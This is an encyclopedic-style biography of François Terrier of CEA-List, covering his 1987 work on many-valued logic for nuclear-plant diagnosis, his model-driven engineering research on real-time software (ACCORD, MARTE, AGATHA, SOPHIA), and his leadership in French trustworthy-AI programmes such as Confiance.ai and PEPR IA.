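# François Terrier: career and work in software engineering and trustworthy AI at CEA-List

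## Education, posts and first research on expert systems

François Terrier is a French computer scientist and research director at CEA-List, the smart digital systems institute of France's Atomic Energy and Alternative Energies Commission (CEA). He joined CEA around 1986 and first worked on expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying if-then rules from human specialists. In 1994 he turned to software and systems engineering. Since about 2019 he has led CEA's work on trustworthy AI, by which he means AI that engineers can show to be safe, robust and secure.

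The French state founded CEA, a public research body, in 1945 to develop nuclear energy. Its name has included the words "and alternative energies" only since 2010, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. According to CEA List's June 2015 slides, *Your innovation partner for the digital transition*, CEA had 16,000 staff in ten research centres, with divisions for defence, low-carbon energy, technological research and fundamental research.

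CEA-List belongs to CEA's technological research division. CEA created it in 2001 around skills first used in the nuclear industry, according to *Laboratoire d'Intégration des Systèmes et Technologies* (2013), an assessment by AERES, the agency that then evaluated French research units. The institute had 630 researchers, technicians and doctoral students in 2013. It now has 1,000 people and an annual budget of €137 million, and gets 80% of its resources from outside, according to its *Rapport scientifique 2025* (2026).

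"Research director" (*directeur de recherche*) is a senior scientific rank in France, roughly comparable to a full professorship, and doesn't require managing anyone. CEA-List has 36 research directors. Above the ordinary grades, it also has twelve fellows and three senior fellows, with one senior fellow each for artificial intelligence, computing architectures and systems engineering.

### Degrees and posts

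Most of the dates come from two short biographical notes. The first accompanies Bonnemay and Terrier's *Logique multivalente pour systèmes de diagnostic et application à la logique ternaire* (1987), a paper in the French journal *Traitement du Signal*. The second opens Terrier's *No Trust without regulation!* (2023). An entry in an official register of research units, RNSR's *DILS Département Ingénierie, Logiciels et Systèmes* (2022), covers his years as a head of department. Two undated web pages cover his more recent posts. One is SIDO Lyon's *François Terrier*, a speaker's biography from a technology trade fair. The other, CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)*, describes a €73 million programme that CEA runs with CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, and Inria, the national institute for computer science.

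| Date | Degree or post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1986 | Joins CEA at Saclay, south of Paris | Bonnemay and Terrier |
| 1987 | Doctorate | Bonnemay and Terrier |
| From 1994 | Directs research on software and systems engineering | Terrier |
| 2008 to 2018 | Head of the software and systems engineering department | RNSR |
| By 2015 | CEA research director | CEA List |
| From 2019 | Builds CEA's trustworthy AI programme | Terrier |
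| From 2020 | Head of CEA's strategic programme on AI | SIDO Lyon |
| From 2022 | Director of Programs of CEA-List | Terrier |
| By 2023 | AI Senior Fellow at CEA | Terrier |
| Programme runs 2023 to 2029 | Programme director of PEPR IA for CEA | CNRS |

Terrier's arrival date at CEA is approximate because the 1987 note gives it only as a year earlier. He and his co-author had already presented the work at a Paris conference in June 1986, so either he arrived in the first half of 1986 or he was already working with his co-author before CEA hired him.

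His department had about 100 people in 2015, 65 of them permanent staff. Only Terrier and Sébastien Gérard held the rank of research director. In 2013 CEA-List had six departments, each with its own research field, and five directorates that cut across them, including one for programmes. AERES found that the heads of those directorates sat on the management committee with the institute's director and deputy director. If that structure was still in place in 2022, Terrier's appointment as Director of Programs took him from heading one field to the management of the whole institute.

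It is uncertain which of these posts he holds in late 2026. The SIDO Lyon page, which shows the fair's 2025 partners, lists him as research director, Senior Fellow and programme director at CEA-List. The CNRS page lists him as one of the three directors of PEPR IA. The institute's May 2026 report confirms that a senior fellowship for AI exists but does not name its holder. No announcement of a successor or retirement was found for any of the posts, but none of these sources dates from the second half of 2026.

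The biographies give different fields for his doctorate. The 1987 note describes him as a doctor of physical sciences, while the 2023 note and the trade-fair page give him a PhD in artificial intelligence. These can both be right, because French universities of the period awarded doctorates under broad headings, and a thesis on automated reasoning could have been labelled physical sciences. The 2023 note lends some support to this reading. It credits him with ten years on expert systems before he changed fields in 1994, which puts the start of that work in 1984, before he entered CEA and presumably during his doctoral studies. But none of the biographies gives the thesis title, supervisor or university, and the title has not turned up elsewhere, so the subject of the thesis is a guess.

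Accounts also differ on when he took charge of AI. Terrier says CEA asked him to build its trustworthy AI programme in 2019, while SIDO Lyon says he took over CEA's strategic programme on artificial intelligence in 2020. These were probably two jobs, since a third biography, RTO Innovation Summit's *François Terrier*, lists him as responsible for both the AI programme of CEA Tech, the technological research division, and the trusted AI strategy of CEA-List. The 2019 date also fits the register, which lists 31 December 2018 as the end of his time as head of department.

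Terrier's role in PEPR IA began before the programme officially started in 2023. LISN's *PEPR IA*, a page from a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay, names him as CEA's "pilot" during the preparations, with Jamal Atif for CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria. The page dates the government's mission letter to 14 December 2022, but it also dates the pilots' submission of their plans to mid-March of that year. The letter more likely came in December 2021, which would mean his role began that winter. Massih-Reza Amini and Karteek Alahari have since replaced Atif and Schoenauer, and Terrier is the only one of the original three whom CNRS still lists.

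Terrier also taught while holding these posts. In 1987 he taught artificial intelligence at Orsay, then called the University of Paris-XI, to students taking a one-year research degree in electronics with an option in information processing. The 2015 slides list him as a professor at INSTN, CEA's school for nuclear science and technology, which probably explains why the RTO Innovation Summit calls him "Prof." A repository for a master's course holds his December 2022 slides, *Responsable development of AI for industry and society*, so he was apparently still lecturing then.

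Two of the six journal articles listed under *François Terrier* in dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, look like the work of a namesake. One is a 1996 article on brain imaging in the *Journal of Digital Imaging*. The other, published in *NeuroImage* in 2002, used functional MRI to study the hearing of people with cochlear electrodes. Neither shares a co-author with any of the software papers. Without these two articles, the list begins in 1997 with work on real-time software, and it omits the 1987 paper.

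### The 1987 paper on uncertain reasoning

According to the 1987 note, Terrier's first work at CEA was research and development on real-time diagnosis for nuclear power stations. A diagnosis system uses readings and alarms to identify the underlying fault quickly enough for operators to respond. Other groups had the same aim. *A Real-Time Expert System for Nuclear Power Plant Failure Diagnosis* (Naito, Sakuma and colleagues, 1987) presented DIAREX, which diagnoses failures in boiling water reactors and offers corrective guidance. In February 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency published a report on the field, *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety*.

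A program that handles only "true" and "false" is poorly suited to a reactor, where a sensor may be faulty, an expert may be unsure of a rule, and some facts stay unknown until another rule supplies them. The same difficulty had arisen in earlier expert systems, including MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections, and PROSPECTOR, which assessed sites for mineral deposits. Bonnemay and Terrier set out to determine how the expert should tell the computer about doubts, how the computer should calculate with them, and in what form the user should receive the conclusions.

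Alain Bonnemay was much more senior than Terrier. He had earned his doctorate in 1968, was a professor at INSTN and was in charge of a research assignment on neural networks. The paper lists their names alphabetically and does not list their individual contributions, so Terrier's share in the theory is unknown.

The method gives every statement P a pair of numbers between 0 and 1:

ε(P) = (α(P), δ(P))

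Here α(P) measures how strongly the evidence supports P, and δ(P) how strongly it counts against P. The pair (1, 0) means P is plainly true, and (0, 1) means it is plainly false. Both numbers can be low when little is known, or high when the evidence conflicts. A single probability cannot represent the two kinds of evidence separately, because raising the probability of P lowers the probability of its opposite by the same amount.

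Two existing theories are special cases. If the numbers add up to 1, they behave as the probabilities of P and of its opposite. If the larger number equals 1, the pair belongs to possibility theory, in which a statement or its opposite must be fully possible. Bonnemay and Terrier regarded possibility theory as a formal version, apart from a few details, of the techniques in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. They wanted a wider framework that avoided some contradictions they saw in its use.

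The logical operations are simple enough to do by hand:

- **not P** = (δ(P), α(P))
- **P and Q** = (min(α(P), α(Q)), max(δ(P), δ(Q)))
- **P or Q** = (max(α(P), α(Q)), min(δ(P), δ(Q)))

If P has the pair (0.8, 0.3) and Q has (0.6, 0.1), then "not P" has (0.3, 0.8), because negation swaps the numbers. "P and Q" has (0.6, 0.3), because a conjunction has the support of its weaker part and the strongest objection to either part. "P or Q" has (0.8, 0.1).

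These rules keep many familiar laws. Two negations cancel out, and De Morgan's law holds, so denying "P and Q" amounts to asserting "not P or not Q". According to an appendix, minimum and maximum are the only operations that satisfy the paper's full set of requirements, provided that the affirmations combine separately from the denials. The law that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true holds in full only for statements that are plainly true or plainly false. With P at (0.8, 0.3), for example, "P and not P" is (0.3, 0.8), which is strong denial but short of complete denial at (0, 1).

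For users who do not want decimals, the paper also restricts both numbers to 0, ½ and 1. The nine possible pairs fall into five verbal classes: affirmed, probable, indeterminate, improbable and denied. The labels help a person read the output, but the computer cannot calculate with them, because two "probable" statements can combine to give different classes. Both (½, 0) and (1, ½) count as "probable", yet joining them with "and" gives (½, ½), which is indeterminate, while joining (½, 0) with itself gives "probable" again. The indeterminate class also covers both (0, 0), which means no evidence, and (1, 1), which is a flat contradiction, so an operator who reads only the label cannot tell them apart.

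### From uncertain rules to conclusions

An expert system needs a way to pass support from a rule's premise to its conclusion. Bonnemay and Terrier start from the principle that applying a rule can only add to what the system knows about the conclusion. If "P implies Q" is certain, the new affirmation of Q must be at least as high as both the old affirmation of Q and the affirmation of P, so its smallest possible value is the larger of those two.

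Rules may be doubtful as well, so each rule receives its own affirmation index. At 0 the rule should have no effect, and at 1 it should behave as certain. This leads to the central formula, in which α⁺(Q) is the affirmation of Q after the inference:

α⁺(Q) = max(α(Q), min(α(P), α(rule)))

The paper's example comes from a pressurised water reactor, the type in most French nuclear plants. The pressuriser is a vessel that keeps the cooling water under high pressure, and its valves open to release steam when the pressure gets too high. If a valve then fails to close, coolant escapes, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The rule, in translation, is that if a pressuriser valve has opened, it will probably not close again.

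The paper gives no numbers for this rule, so the ones here are illustrative. Let P be "the valve has opened", with α(P) = 0.9 because the sensor is good but not perfect. Let Q be "the valve will not close", with a prior affirmation of 0.2, and let the rule have an index of 0.7. Then α⁺(Q) = max(0.2, min(0.9, 0.7)) = 0.7. A perfect sensor would not change the result, because the rule's index limits it to 0.7. With a poor sensor and α(P) = 0.5, the result would drop to 0.5.

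When several rules support the same conclusion, the system keeps the highest value. If one rule supports Q at 0.7, a second that supports it at 0.6 leaves it at 0.7. MYCIN's method let separate pieces of evidence reinforce each other and would have combined 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.88. Taking the maximum is more cautious. The order of the rules does not matter, and counting the same evidence twice cannot raise a conclusion's value, which is a real risk when one sensor feeds many rules. However, two independent signs of a stuck valve count for no more than the stronger one.

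Evidence against Q enters through rules that conclude "not Q", since the affirmation of "not Q" is the same number as the denial of Q. If a drop in flow suggested at 0.6 that the valve had closed, Q would be (0.7, 0.6), and the operator could see a conflict that a single number would hide. The paper gives no procedure for resolving this conflict. The general formula also can never lower an affirmation, which is awkward in a plant where a valve may stick and then close five minutes later.

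Bonnemay and Terrier acknowledged that an index below 1 could be misused for rules such as "birds generally fly", because a program applying that rule automatically would conclude that the ostrich generally flies. They saw more promise in using the index for physical dependencies like that of the valve. They also left out rules whose conclusion contains an "or", which they called a special problem. This is a serious gap for diagnosis, because an alarm often indicates a fault in one component or another without identifying which.

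The last part of the paper describes a simpler logic with three values, where 1 means affirmed, ½ indeterminate and 0 denied. "And" again takes the smaller value, "or" takes the larger, and "not" swaps 1 and 0 but leaves ½ unchanged. Terrier and Bonnemay had already worked on this logic in a CEA report with a third author, Descamps. Its advantage is that every expression always has a value, even when some of its parts are unknown. For example, "the valve is open or the pump has failed" gets the value 1 as soon as the valve is known to be open, so the program doesn't have to wait for information about the pump.

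In this version a whole set of rules about Q reduces to one formula:

Q(new) = [Q₀ ∧ ¬L(any premise)] ∨ L(affirming premise) ∨ [½ ∧ L(premise for "indeterminate")]

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not". L turns 1 into 1 and everything else into 0, so only an established premise counts. If no premise is established, Q keeps its default value Q₀, which is usually its previous value, or ½ if Q was unknown. An established premise that affirms Q sets it to 1. If the only established premise denies Q, all three terms are 0, and so is Q. A conclusion can therefore be withdrawn, which the general formula does not allow. The formula is biased towards affirmation, so Q becomes 1 when one established rule affirms it and another denies it. The three values cannot express "probably", so the 0.7 of the valve rule is lost and the expert must choose between a firm conclusion and none.

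The paper is mathematical and reports no trial on plant data. Its introduction leaves the software to a later document, and its conclusion names a language for writing expert rules as the next step. Every result depends on an index such as 0.7, but the paper gives no method for choosing one. In the same year, Naito and colleagues described a system they had developed for a particular type of reactor. There is no record of whether the French method ever ran in a control room.

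Research on this kind of reasoning has continued. *L'IA symbolique et le dépassement de la logique classique* (2024), a historical survey, treats many-valued logics as one of the points where logic programming and knowledge representation research met. *ExpressIF® 3* (2025), a CEA-List announcement, describes a rule-based system that the institute still develops and that draws conclusions from imprecise sensor data or human reports, though nothing connects Terrier with it. Little is documented about his own remaining years in the field. The 2023 note mentions three-valued, temporal and fuzzy logics, the last of which allow degrees of truth, and then moves directly to 1994 and software engineering.

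## Model-driven engineering for real-time and safety-critical systems

From 1994 Terrier worked mainly on real-time software, which must produce correct results before a deadline. A cruise control that disengages two seconds after the driver brakes is faulty even if its calculations are correct. Such faults are hard to find by reading code, because an ordinary program specifies what to compute and in what order, but not when. Timing also depends on what else is using the processor. A function that takes 5 milliseconds on its own may take 20 milliseconds when other tasks interrupt it. Ishikawa, Tokuda and Mercer, who wrote about the real-time language RTC++, criticised traditional languages for offering no way to state or analyse timing.

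Terrier used model-driven engineering, in which engineers build a precise model of a system and then derive code, tests and analyses from it. The obvious notation was the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software, but McLaughlin and Moore (1998), in *Real-Time Extensions to UML*, judged it insufficient for timing, concurrency (several activities running at once) and hardware interfaces. Terrier and Gérard (2005), in *UML for real-time*, listed just two types of time data in UML, one for moments and one for expressions that yield moments, neither of which expresses how long a task takes.

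### ACCORD and the real-time object

In *Real-Time Modeling with UML* (1998), Lanusse, Gérard and Terrier presented ACCORD, a method for designing real-time software that they later renamed ACCORD/UML. Its central idea, the real-time object, had appeared in *A Real Time Object Model*, a 1996 conference paper with Terrier as first author.

In object-oriented programming, an object combines data with the operations that act on it. An ordinary object's operations run as part of whichever task called them, whereas a real-time object has its own processing capacity and can work in parallel with others. ACCORD prevents parallel operations from corrupting an object's data by letting any number of them read it at once but requiring an operation that changes it to run alone, so a display can't read a speed that another task has only half updated.

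One real-time object can call another and wait for the answer, or continue running and retrieve the answer later from a "reply box". It can also broadcast a signal without identifying which objects will react. The designer attaches time limits to the resulting operations. A limit can be a deadline, or a "ready time" before which the operation must not start.

By 2000 CEA had tools that turned these models into running programs. A generator inside Objecteering, a commercial modelling tool, translated diagrams of an object's behaviour into C++. The code ran on a small kernel that scheduled the task with the nearest deadline first, so deadlines in the model helped determine the order of execution. A layer beneath the kernel hid the differences between operating systems.

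### A cruise control, step by step

The first applications included railways, which Gérard, Lanusse and Terrier covered in *A Train Control Modeling with the Real-Time Object Paradigm* (1998). *UML pour le temps réel*, an undated tutorial by Terrier and Gérard from Terrier's years as head of department, shows the method in more detail through the design of a car's cruise control that works only at 50 km/h or above. The cruise control must start within 500 ms of the driver's request and stop within 500 ms of braking, or within 100 ms of the car dropping below 50 km/h. Pressing the accelerator suspends it within 200 ms, and releasing the pedal reactivates it within 250 ms.

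The designers begin with a dictionary of the written specification. Nouns become candidate objects or outside "actors", verbs become operations, and a separate column records time limits. They then draw the boundary of the system. Seven actors lie outside it, including the pedals, the speedometer and the engine. For each use of the system they draw the sequence of messages and mark times on it. With t1 as the arrival of the driver's command and t2 as the end of the display update, the limit is:

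t2 − t1 < 500 ms

The next step is the internal structure, which has three main parts: a controller for the cruise control, a controller for the speedometer and the law that calculates engine torque. The two controllers become active objects because they must react to signals on their own. The torque law stays passive because it only calculates when another object calls it.

Each controller's behaviour is described in two views. A "protocol" view lists the operations that are legal in each state, and a "triggering" view specifies what the controller must do when a signal arrives. The same signal can have different effects in different states. The speedometer controller, for example, may read the speed only in its acquisition state, and it moves to a waiting state if communication with the speedometer fails. Detailed calculations go into separate diagrams, so the torque law is easier to change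 without disturbing the control logic.

The example also contains the kind of timing problem that such a model can expose. The speedometer takes a reading twice a second, so nearly 500 ms can pass before the software can detect that the car has dropped below 50 km/h. The software can therefore meet the 100 ms limit only if it is measured from the reading. The specification gives four ways to stop the cruise control, but Terrier and Gérard identified scenarios for only three, omitting the drop below 50 km/h, which has the shortest time limit.

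### MARTE and the use of timing annotations

ACCORD was CEA's own method. To make timing models usable across companies, the field needed a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), the consortium that maintains UML. An OMG tutorial by Bran Selic, a specialist in real-time modelling, had introduced an earlier UML extension for schedulability, performance and time. MARTE, a UML extension for modelling and analysing real-time and embedded systems, succeeded that extension.

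Terrier contributed to the research behind MARTE, while Gérard had the leading role in the standard. The workshop programme in *MARTES 2006 at MoDELS 2006* (Gerard, Graf and colleagues, 2006) lists a paper by both men and three co-authors on a UML standard for schedulability analysis, the study of whether tasks can meet their deadlines. Gérard chaired the MARTE standardisation task force, according to his SAI Conference speaker profile, *sebastien gerard*. The cruise-control tutorial gives the clearest link with ACCORD. Plain UML doesn't specify whether an active object handles several requests at once or one at a time, so Terrier and Gérard recommended specifying this with either ACCORD's real-time object or MARTE.

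A small calculation shows what a timing annotation makes possible. Suppose a model contains two periodic tasks. One needs at most 2 ms of processor time every 10 ms, and the other needs at most 5 ms every 20 ms. Together they use this share of the processor:

U = 2/10 + 5/20 = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45

Assume that the tasks are independent, that each must finish before its next period begins, and that the task with the shorter period can always interrupt the other. Liu and Layland proved in 1973 that n such tasks will always meet their deadlines if

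U ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1)

For two tasks the limit is 2(√2 − 1), or about 82.8%, so at 45% both tasks will meet their deadlines. If both become ready together, the longer one waits 2 ms, runs for 5 ms and finishes after 7 ms, before its deadline at 20 ms.

Tasks can still meet their deadlines when the load is above the limit. If the longer task needed 14 ms, the load would be 90%, but the processor would still finish in time. In 20 ms it would do 14 ms of work for that task and two 2 ms runs of the other, 18 ms in all. ACCORD's kernel instead gave priority to the task with the nearest deadline, and the limit for that policy is 100% under the same assumptions.

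Once the times and periods are in the model, a tool can repeat this check whenever a designer changes one. *High level modeling for Real-time applications*, a Spanish project, derived both the timing analysis and the code from UML models. But the analysis is only as accurate as the execution times engineers enter, and real car software often doesn't meet the analysis's simple assumptions.

Terrier's group studied that difficulty with AUTOSAR, the car industry's de facto standard for software architecture. *AUTOSAR vs. MARTE for Enabling Timing Analysis of Automotive Applications* (Anssi, Gérard and colleagues, 2011) set out what a modelling language must express for timing analysis and compared AUTOSAR and MARTE against that list. A companion study, *Requirements and Solutions for Timing Analysis of Automotive Systems* (Anssi, Gérard and colleagues), assessed two open-source analysis tools,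 MAST and Cheddar. Terrier co-authored both papers and a 2013 journal article on the gap between standard schedulability tests and automotive tasks.

### Moving software between platforms

Terrier's best-documented contribution to MARTE concerns the operating systems that real-time software runs on. Engineers usually wrote a separate translation from model to code for each system, which mixed knowledge of the application with details of the platform. *Contribution à la modélisation explicite des plates-formes d'exécution pour l'IDM* (Thomas, Delatour et al., 2014), first published in 2007 with Terrier as third author, proposed describing each platform in its own model. Its modeling language, Software Resource Modeling (SRM), became part of MARTE.

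SRM labels each feature of a platform by its role. OSEK/VDX, a standard for car operating systems, has a "BasicTask" with an attribute called "priority". ARINC-653, its counterpart in aircraft, has a "Process" with an attribute called "prio". Because these features have the same SRM labels, a general algorithm can match them. Thomas and colleagues used it to move part of a small robot controller from OSEK/VDX to ARINC-653, turning a BasicTask with priority 10 into a Process with priority 10.

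The researchers noted that that result also exposed a flaw. Priority 10 is high in OSEK/VDX but may not be high in ARINC-653, so a correct match of names can still produce the wrong behaviour. SRM captured the meaning of 70% of the resources in OSEK/VDX and 80% of those in ARINC-653, mostly tasks and the means by which they communicate. Clocks and operating modes needed other models. The algorithm handled only structure and one-to-one matches, so it could help an engineer port an application but could not complete the port alone.

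### Tests and safety targets from models

AGATHA, a CEA tool, generated tests from models, including models built with ACCORD. It treated each input as a symbol and recorded the conditions for following each path through the model, because testing every possible input is impractical when a variable can take millions of values. *Automatic Test Generation with AGATHA* (Bigot, Faivre and colleagues, 2003) described how the tool worked. A longer journal article on it followed in 2004, with Terrier listed last of six authors.

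In the cruise control, for example, a request to start follows one path if the speed v is at least 50 and another if v < 50. AGATHA would pass each condition to a solver, which finds a value that satisfies it, such as 80 for the first and 30 for the second. These two tests then represent all speeds. Longer paths accumulate more conditions, so AGATHA used over 300 rewriting rules to simplify the conditions and discarded paths that repeated earlier ones.

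One test per path can still miss an error at the boundary. If a programmer wrote "greater than 50" instead of "at least 50", the tests at 80 and 30 would both pass. Tests generated from a model also can't reveal errors in the model itself. Bigot and colleagues aimed to cover every symbolic path, but they were still developing methods to ensure that the calculation always finished. They reported no count of errors found in industrial software.

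The group later applied modelling to safety analysis. In *SOPHIA*, Cancila, Terrier and colleagues (2009) worked with the train manufacturer Alstom on a language that puts safety data in the same model as the system's design. Railway engineers first decide on a "tolerable accident rate", which is how often an accident may occur. That rate helps determine each function's safety integrity level, from 0 to 4, and a high level may require duplicate hardware. Engineers usually looked up the rate by hand in tables, separately from the design work.

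SOPHIA automated the lookup. In the example table, the highest frequency rated below "intolerable" for an accident with "critical" consequences is "remote", which a second table defines as between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ events per hour. The algorithm takes the lower end, so the target is 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one accident in 100 million hours. Engineers can override the figure in exceptional cases, but they must justify the difference.

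This calculation sets a target but does not show that a train meets it. When Cancila and colleagues published, they were still running tests on real industrial cases and had not yet proved mathematically that the values spread correctly through a design. CEA researchers later extended the work in *Model-Driven Multi-Level Safety Analysis of Critical Systems*, which presents a Sophia framework that performs several safety analyses automatically and connects the model to formal analysis tools. The paper includes a case study from transport.

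### Objections to model-driven engineering

A common objection is that engineers must learn the notation and build the models before they have any software to show. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that translating models into code required expertise in modelling, the application and the platform. Their solution was to write one general translation and keep the platform's details in a reusable model. This helps if many products use the same platform, but much less for a single product. Their method, AGATHA and SOPHIA were all meant to save time, but none of the studies measured the hours saved.

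Companies also risk depending on one tool. ACCORD's code generator, for instance, worked inside a commercial product. Open standards such as UML and MARTE reduce this risk, as does open-source software, because a company can keep using its models if a supplier closes. But a code generator written for one tool may still not work with another.

The most persistent problem is that the model and the code drift apart. If programmers correct the code without updating the model, later analyses of the model no longer match the system. Even the cruise-control tutorial is slightly inconsistent, since the text describes stopping with the start/stop button but the diagram shows a signal from the on/off button. Advocates reply that engineers should change only the model and regenerate the code, and that software should check the rest. *A Model-Driven Engineering Framework* proposes continuous checks of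 this kind for ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard.

Terrier also worked on this problem, co-writing a 2017 paper on keeping descriptions of a system consistent during agile development, in which teams change software in short cycles. The problem remained unsolved in aerospace six years later. IRT Saint Exupéry's *MBSA Modelling guide and validation report* (2023) came from a project in which Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Thales and others were still developing ways to guarantee that safety analyses agree with system models.

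### Collaborators and industrial work

Gérard was by far Terrier's most frequent co-author, with more than 50 joint publications in dblp. The table lists six collaborators, the main subjects they worked on with Terrier, and the years of their joint software-engineering papers in dblp.

| Collaborator | Years | Work with Terrier |
|---|---|---|
| Sébastien Gérard | 1998 to 2014 | ACCORD, MARTE, modelling languages and timing analysis |
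| Agnès Lanusse | 1998 to 2008 | ACCORD, then fault-tolerant components |
| Chokri Mraidha | 2003 to 2011 | Models of behaviour, execution of MARTE models, efficient generated code |
| Ansgar Radermacher | 2004 to 2011 | Software components and code generation for embedded systems |
| Arnaud Cuccuru | 2007 to 2014 | The exact meaning and execution of UML models |
| Bran Selic | 2007 to 2011 | Real-time modelling languages and combining UML extensions |

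Cuccuru co-wrote two 2014 papers with Jérémie Tatibouet, Gérard and Terrier on how models that use UML extensions should run. The papers build on fUML, a subset of UML precise enough for a computer to execute. The European research project MegaMaRt2 lists Moka, the simulation engine of the Papyrus modelling tool, among the programs that can run fUML models.

Terrier is first author of only three of his software-engineering publications listed in dblp from 1997 to 2017, two from 2000 and one from 2006. Later, he probably directed or supervised research more often than he carried out the studies himself, although the papers do not list each author's contribution.

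Papyrus was Gérard's project rather than Terrier's. According to his Eclipse Foundation profile, Gérard leads the open-source tool and has represented CEA at OMG for more than 20 years. He also ran LISE, the laboratory for model-driven engineering of embedded systems in Terrier's department. Terrier therefore oversaw the laboratory, and he co-wrote much of its research.

LISE had 47 people in June 2015, according to CEA List. They designed modelling languages and tools, took part in standards bodies and carried out expert assessments and audits for industry. The institute offered Papyrus for robotics, cars, aircraft electronics, telecommunications and energy. It also promoted Frama-C, an open-source tool that checks C programs using formal methods, or mathematical proof techniques. Its examples for Frama-C included the Airbus A380 programme, nuclear plant software and the certification of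 health robots. CEA List described both tools as widely adopted but did not say how many users they had.

In *Integrating Model-based Formal Timing Analysis in the Industrial Development Process*, Henia, Rioux and colleagues applied some of the same ideas to satellite software, bringing model-based timing analysis into its development at Thales. Laurent Rioux is apparently the same researcher who wrote with Terrier in 1997 about scheduling real-time objects.

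## Trustworthy AI programmes and research since 2017

Terrier's published work turned to AI after he was appointed in 2019 to build CEA's trustworthy AI programme. For 2015 to 2019, dblp lists only one paper, the 2017 study of agile development. From 2020 to March 2025 it lists ten works, all on machine learning or the safety of AI systems.

As head of his modelling department, Terrier had led work on open tool chains that covered a system's whole development, from requirements to equipment integration. Neural networks don't fit easily into such a chain because engineers train them on examples instead of writing rules, so there is often no precise statement of what a network should do.

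CEA-List's "responsible AI" programme now covers trust and frugality (getting good results with less data and computing power). *Responsible artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the institute's 2024 activity report, traces the research on trust to CEA's decades of work on software safety and security. It lists five advances for that year, including a formal verification competition win by PyRAT, a CEA tool that proves properties of neural networks. The chapter credits the advances to the institute and does not name Terrier.

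### Confiance.ai and "The wall of safety for AI"

The Confiance.ai programme developed methods and tools for putting AI into critical systems such as cars and aircraft. It started in January 2021 with a four-year budget of €45 million. Its founders were CEA, Inria, two technological research institutes (IRT SystemX and IRT Saint Exupéry) and nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo). SystemX led the programme.

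Terrier presented Confiance.ai to other researchers with Bertrand Braunschweig of SystemX and Rodolphe Gelin of Renault. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) described the programme's approach after the first year, and SafeAI's workshop schedule, *Confiance.ai*, lists all three as presenters on 1 March 2022. Neither document gives Terrier a post in the programme, and in 2024 the presidents of its steering and executive committees came from Thales and Air Liquide. He probably took part as the head of CEA's AI programme. Confiance.ai also funded at least two of the research papers he co-wrote.

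The 2022 paper describes "walls" that could halt AI and bring on a third "AI winter", after the collapses of funding and interest in the 1970s and 1990s. The main text lists five: trust, energy, safety, interaction with humans, and "inhumanity", meaning that machines lack common sense and causal reasoning. The abstract counts security separately, making six. Most affect safety. An attacker could make a car accelerate instead of stopping by slightly altering an image, and a system that misunderstood an instruction could supply the wrong medicine. The programme left "inhumanity" to long-term research. No third winter has followed, and machine reasoning has advanced much faster since 2022 than expected in the paper.

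The paper is more useful on engineering, which it divides into managing data, training a model, verifying it and deploying it. It mentions more than 40 technical challenges. One is to build components that monitor whether they are still within their "operational design domain", the conditions engineers designed them for. This requires defining the domain precisely, raising an alert near its boundary and stopping the system outside it.

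Renault supplied a test case, a camera system that checks welds on car chassis. It classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers did not trust it. The researchers added blur, lighting changes and dead pixels to the photographs and measured how the error grew with the size of the disturbance. To check that the system based its classifications on the weld, they also used software that highlights the part of an image that led to a decision.

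Neither test shows whether the system is safe enough. Any camera system will fail if its images are blurred enough, so someone who knows the factory must decide which disturbances are realistic. The programme tried about a dozen explanation methods, and Braunschweig and colleagues found that none fully met the needs of users, designers and certifiers. They expected even less from tests of purchased components such as smart cameras, whose suppliers keep the code and training data secret. For those, they thought the programme would mainly help buyers ask the supplier good questions.

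CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* reports that by March 2024 the programme had published 120 documents and a method for the whole engineering process, along with more than 60 software components, about half of them developed in the programme. It had 25 industrial and 17 academic partners. The weld inspection was the first full trial of the method, but the announcement does not mention whether Renault's quality managers accepted the system.

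Air Liquide used the tools to count gas bottles at night and in bad weather. Software removed raindrops and snowflakes from the pictures and turned night scenes into daylight ones, so the company did not have to retrain its counting model. Precision rose above 98%, though CEA-List gives no earlier figure.

### After Confiance.ai

The programme ended in September 2024. Its members planned a European Trustworthy AI Foundation, further research and a start-up, according to the trade publication ActuIA. The foundation apparently became the European Trustworthy AI Association, which now maintains the method and the open-source tools. IRT SystemX's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes the association to industrial companies led by SystemX. The same page lists Safenai, a spin-off of CEA and SystemX that sells an online service for validating AI systems and monitoring them in use.

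IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced a successor project, CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), on 26 June 2026. It will run for 48 months and extend the Confiance.ai method to generative AI and to hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with physical models or explicit rules. Its roughly ten test cases include a chatbot that answers questions about past flights, a tool that helps air traffic controllers sequence arrivals and departures, and a system that proposes ship routes. The method had focused on image recognition and other data-based AI. Chatbots are harder to test than these systems because they can phrase a wrong answer in many ways.

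The companies in CSIA are Thales, Safran, Naval Group, Sopra Steria, Octopize and Safenai. The academic partners are SystemX, Paris-Saclay University and ONERA, France's aerospace research centre. CEA's spin-off is taking part, but CEA itself is not.

### Setting up PEPR IA

Terrier's role is much clearer in PEPR IA, which funds more fundamental research. The government gave CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to design the programme. Terrier, Jamal Atif and Marc Schoenauer consulted the French research community and received 252 responses. With five outside experts they reduced these to nine topics, each with enough researchers to support a project. LISN gives the later steps:

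- **Mid-March 2022:** the three send the project outlines and their own scoping document to ANR, France's research funding agency.
- **Summer and autumn 2022:** independent experts approve the plans, followed by ANR.
- **March and April 2023:** the research groups submit full versions.
- **Autumn 2023:** all nine projects have contracts.

CEA's press release for the public launch on 25 March 2024, *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), supports a date of December 2021 for the government's mission letter. It dates the second phase of France's national AI strategy, which includes the programme, to 8 November 2021.

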